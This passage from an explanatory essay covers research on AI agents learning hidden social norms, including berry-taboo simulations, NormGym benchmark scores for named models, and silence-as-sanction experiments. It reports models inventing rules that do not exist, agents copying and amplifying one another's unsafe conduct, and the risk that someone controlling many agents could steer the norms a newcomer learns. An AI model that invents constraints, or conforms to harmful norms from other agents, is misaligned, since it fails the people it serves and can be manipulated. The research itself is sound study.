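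A group may decide which actions are acceptable through gossip or through an institution such as a court. Newcomers then need to know which institution people follow. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes an agent that predicts whether the community will criticise an action and whether a given institution will. The agent learns to trust the institution whose verdicts match the community's sanctions. When the number of other agents grew, the agent learned to disobey an institution that nobody else followed.

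The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also defines these ideas mathematically. A classification is a function *C* that assigns 0 or 1 to each action in each state of a stochastic game, and a second function describes how agents respond to violations. An agent is ε-competent across a range of communities if it does at most ε worse than an agent that already knew their norms. Suppose a community is equally likely to require people to leave by the left door or by the right door, and anyone who breaks the rule loses 20 points. A newcomer who must leave before seeing anyone else do so will lose 10 points on average, so ε cannot be below 10. If the newcomer can watch someone leave first, the loss can fall to zero.

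An agent can be competent in this sense and still behave badly. A carer who steals from residents only when nobody is looking avoids every sanction. The essay therefore defines a second measure, sanction regret, as the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond what an agent following the equilibrium would take, with later actions counting for less. This measure includes violations that nobody notices, so the carer's thefts count.

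### Silly rules and poisonous berries

Many norms, such as rules about hats or rude hand gestures, have no obvious use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield called these silly rules and proved that, in their model, groups with more of them do better if the rules have no downside. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) then tested whether silly rules help agents learn.

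In their simulation, eight agents move around a two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps and earn 4 points for each berry they eat. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts earning only 1 point per berry. Each agent is a separate neural network that begins by acting at random and learns from its own rewards.

Agents can also fire a beam at one another. The shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35, but if the target has eaten a taboo berry, the shooter gains 15 points instead. Offenders change colour, which other agents can see but the offenders cannot. The researchers compared worlds with no taboo, with a taboo on pink berries, and with taboos on pink berries and harmless teal ones.

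Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They lost 3 points on every later berry, but by then they had eaten so many others that they couldn't link the loss to the poisonous one. A 35-point punishment soon after eating a pink berry is much easier to learn from. Under both sets of taboos, agents learned to avoid the poison, and their groups then earned more points than those without a taboo, even counting the points lost through punishment.

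The pointless taboo on teal berries raised earnings further for part of the training. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of taboos and split the training into ten periods. Populations with the pointless taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

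The researchers attribute the benefit to practice. Punishing any offence takes the same skill, because an agent has to chase the offender and hit it. The second taboo produced more offenders early on, so agents became good at punishing sooner, which taught everyone to avoid pink berries sooner. To check this, they put single agents in a room with only one berry or one offender. Those trained with the silly rule punished the offender faster and avoided the poison more. Populations that punished more early in training also spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 with one taboo and −0.39 with two, though the second could easily be chance in a sample of 15.

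The agents learned to obey and enforce taboos that the experimenters had chosen. The experimenters also gave them a motive to enforce the taboos by awarding 15 points for each offender they punished. Researchers still don't know why people punish offenders when they are only bystanders. Bystanders may enjoy punishing wrongdoers, fear being punished if they don't, or want to show support for the group's rules.

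### Finding a hidden norm in NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether AI agents can work out a norm they haven't been told. A newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The others are subject to a norm that the newcomer doesn't know. Agents are physically able to break the norm, but when one does, a red cross appears on it for one step, visible to everyone.

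The researchers made the norms arbitrary so that a language model couldn't recall them from its training. There are 50, in four families.

| Family | Number of norms | Example | What decides whether an action is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door. | Where the agent goes |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns. | When or how it moves |
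| Coordination | 16 | The queue starts one step to the left of the counter, then runs straight back. | Where the others are |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right. | Who is using a shared resource, or whose turn it is |

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. It sees every agent's position, group and action, and any red crosses. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are usually violations to learn from. After each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then keeps its final belief, unrevised, for three new episodes in the café and three in a different place.

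Each goal is worth 10 points and each violation subtracts 20. In every test the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent cannot comply by luck. It also cannot succeed by standing still, because the main score, joint success, requires reaching both goals without a violation. The table gives percentages for the café, except in the column for new places.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new places | Goals reached |
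|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
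| Trial-and-error learner, image network | 44.4 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Trial-and-error learner, simpler network | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human attempt | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 | 100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers gave it the norm, so most of its failures came from not identifying the norm. The best language models also kept most of their success in new places, while the trial-and-error learners did not, despite a million training steps on each norm.

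The human figures show that people can solve the tasks, but not how well they usually do. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues kept only the best attempt. The models would also score higher if each had four attempts per norm and only the best counted. The strongest models of December 2026 are also newer than any in the table.

### Learning from other people's behaviour

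In principle, a newcomer can learn a lot by watching people comply. Suppose it thinks four possibilities are equally likely: there is no rule about doors, the bottom door is off limits, the right door is off limits, or everyone must leave by the left door. If people choose at random among the permitted doors, the probability that five in a row leave by the left door is 1/243 if there is no rule, 1/32 if either the bottom or the right door is off limits, and 1 if everyone must use the left door. By Bayes' rule, a newcomer who sees this should be 94 percent sure that everyone must use the left door. If the next person leaves by the bottom door and gets no red cross, the newcomer can rule out that everyone must use the left door.

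Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn shared rules by this kind of reasoning. Their experiments cover only how agents learn what the rules are, not why an agent would obey them, partly because designers can often make compliance one of a machine's goals.

The language models in NormGym made little use of such evidence. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Other agents then made 173 such moves and none drew a red cross, but the model kept its belief until it received a penalty itself. Human participants more often said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on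 their own mistakes.

Stronger models also tended to infer rules that didn't exist. When the norm was a queue that bends to the left, Claude Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several no-go areas. Of all the rules in its final beliefs, 43 percent were invented and another 29 percent only repeated its instructions. An invented rule lowers joint success only if it leads the agent to miss a goal or break the real norm, so a high score shows that an agent behaved acceptably, but not that it understood the norm. In a nursing home, a robot that invented no-go areas might never break a norm but still fail to reach someone who needed help.

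Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rate rose from 0 to at most 13.7 percent, or about 7 of 51 tests. The best result came from training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether others' actions were permitted. Even then, it barely revised its beliefs in response to what others did.

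### When the only sanction is silence

A red cross shows who broke the norm and when. Real communities are often less clear, and people may simply stop replying. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a group of language-model agents that discuss difficult exam questions. The group has a hidden norm about how to write, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If a newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." and withhold reasoning that would have helped the newcomer answer correctly.

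The study used 48 such norms. A newcomer that only remembered its last ten discussions almost never followed the norm, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. Newcomers did much better when a separate component studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's, but results varied widely with the type of norm and the model.

These components also copied other agents' personal habits. In one test, the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the learned rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Individual members happened to use these, but nobody enforced them. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones also copied habits, though somewhat less.

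Children also imitate pointless actions, but they do it less when they lose something by it. To test whether the agents would also imitate less, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave some members wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. The agents kept copying. With the best model, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half. The word limit may explain part of the drop, since it leaves less room for reasoning and would make a norm such as "write more than 400 words" impossible to follow.

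NormGym's results are more favourable. Li and colleagues added a meaningless habit to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, and the model still succeeded every time on six of them. This test was easier because it used only norms the model could already learn, and the red crosses showed exactly which actions were violations. When silence is the only sanction, a newcomer must work out which of a message's many features caused offence. It could do this by changing one feature at a time, but a real group might lose patience.

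### Harmful norms and rare sanctions

An agent that learns norms well will learn bad ones as readily as good ones. If the staff of a nursing home routinely ignore residents who say no, and nobody objects, a robot that learns from sanctions will learn that it may ignore Ana too. Norms can also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on children's stories, as some researchers have proposed, could pick up attitudes to parenting that people have since abandoned and help them persist.

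*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language-model agents that only talk to one another develop their own conventions, as well as metanorms like the one in Axelrod's simulation. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a small, committed minority of such agents can switch a whole population to a different convention once it reaches a critical size. Someone who controlled enough agents could therefore change what a newcomer learns. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, mentions the related risk that agents will conform to one another's unsafe behaviour and amplify it.

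Serious wrongs present a different difficulty, because the carer may never see anyone commit them. It may see a dozen people scolded for taking the wrong chair but nobody punished for poisoning a resident. In Hadfield's theory, people's reliable avoidance of something they could gain from is itself evidence of a norm. But the models in NormGym hardly used this kind of evidence. They learned mainly from their own violations, and a robot cannot be allowed to poison someone in order to learn that poisoning is forbidden.

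Avoidance is also ambiguous. If no carer ever enters Ana's room at night, the reason could be her privacy, her sleep, or a lock on the door. All three explanations fit every ordinary night, and they predict different behavior only when something unusual happens, such as a cry for help. Sugden raised the same problem about conventions, pointing out that ten Fridays at Luigi's fit many patterns.

Hadfield and her co-authors also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that ignore court orders. Otherwise, they argue, people who deal mostly with machines will have less reason to behave well. Current models may not be ready for this. In experiments, people contribute more to a shared fund when they can pay to punish those who give little. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that giving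 language-model agents the same option lowered contributions for four of the nine models compared.

A designer could keep a few explicit prohibitions and let the agent learn the rest, much as Alcaraz combines written norms with a trial-and-error learner. The robot would have a rule against poisoning from the start and would learn about armchairs by watching. Someone would still have to write the prohibitions and decide which norms are too important to leave to learning.

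### Scoring the learner

Exact definitions also return as soon as anyone tests a learner. Behind each norm in NormGym is a formula that the newcomer never sees. For "everyone must leave by the left door", it is

*x*′ ∈ *D* ⇒ *x*′ = *d*_A,

where *x*′ is the square an agent moves to, *D* is the set of doors and *d*_A is the left door. The program evaluates this formula at every step to decide who gets a red cross, and uses the same verdicts to calculate the newcomer's score. Köster and colleagues likewise specified which berries were taboo, and many of the writing norms in Wynn and colleagues' study come from a test whose instructions a program can check.

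*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that researchers studying norms in AI usually limit what they can find, because they design how norms spread, build human ways of handling norms into the agents, or test only for human abilities. Such experiments could miss any norms that language models sustain by an unfamiliar mechanism. A more open search would still need some criterion for recognising a norm.

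A real nursing home has no hidden formula for an evaluator to consult. The evaluator could count how often people reprimand the robot, but this measures competence and misses anything nobody notices or dares to criticise. Calculating sanction regret requires the classification *C* itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes that new institutions supply it for AI agents. Panels of citizens and experts would write a specification, label examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and answer agents' questions about new cases. The specification would be open to conflicting readings, like the AI constitutions described earlier, though the panels could settle disputes case by case.

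The people who supply the labels may also disagree. Suppose the robot asks Ana three times whether she wants help, and she refuses twice before giving in. A nurse might label this as persistence, while Ana might say that the robot ignored her refusals. Someone has to decide whose label to use before scoring what the robot has learned about respecting a refusal.
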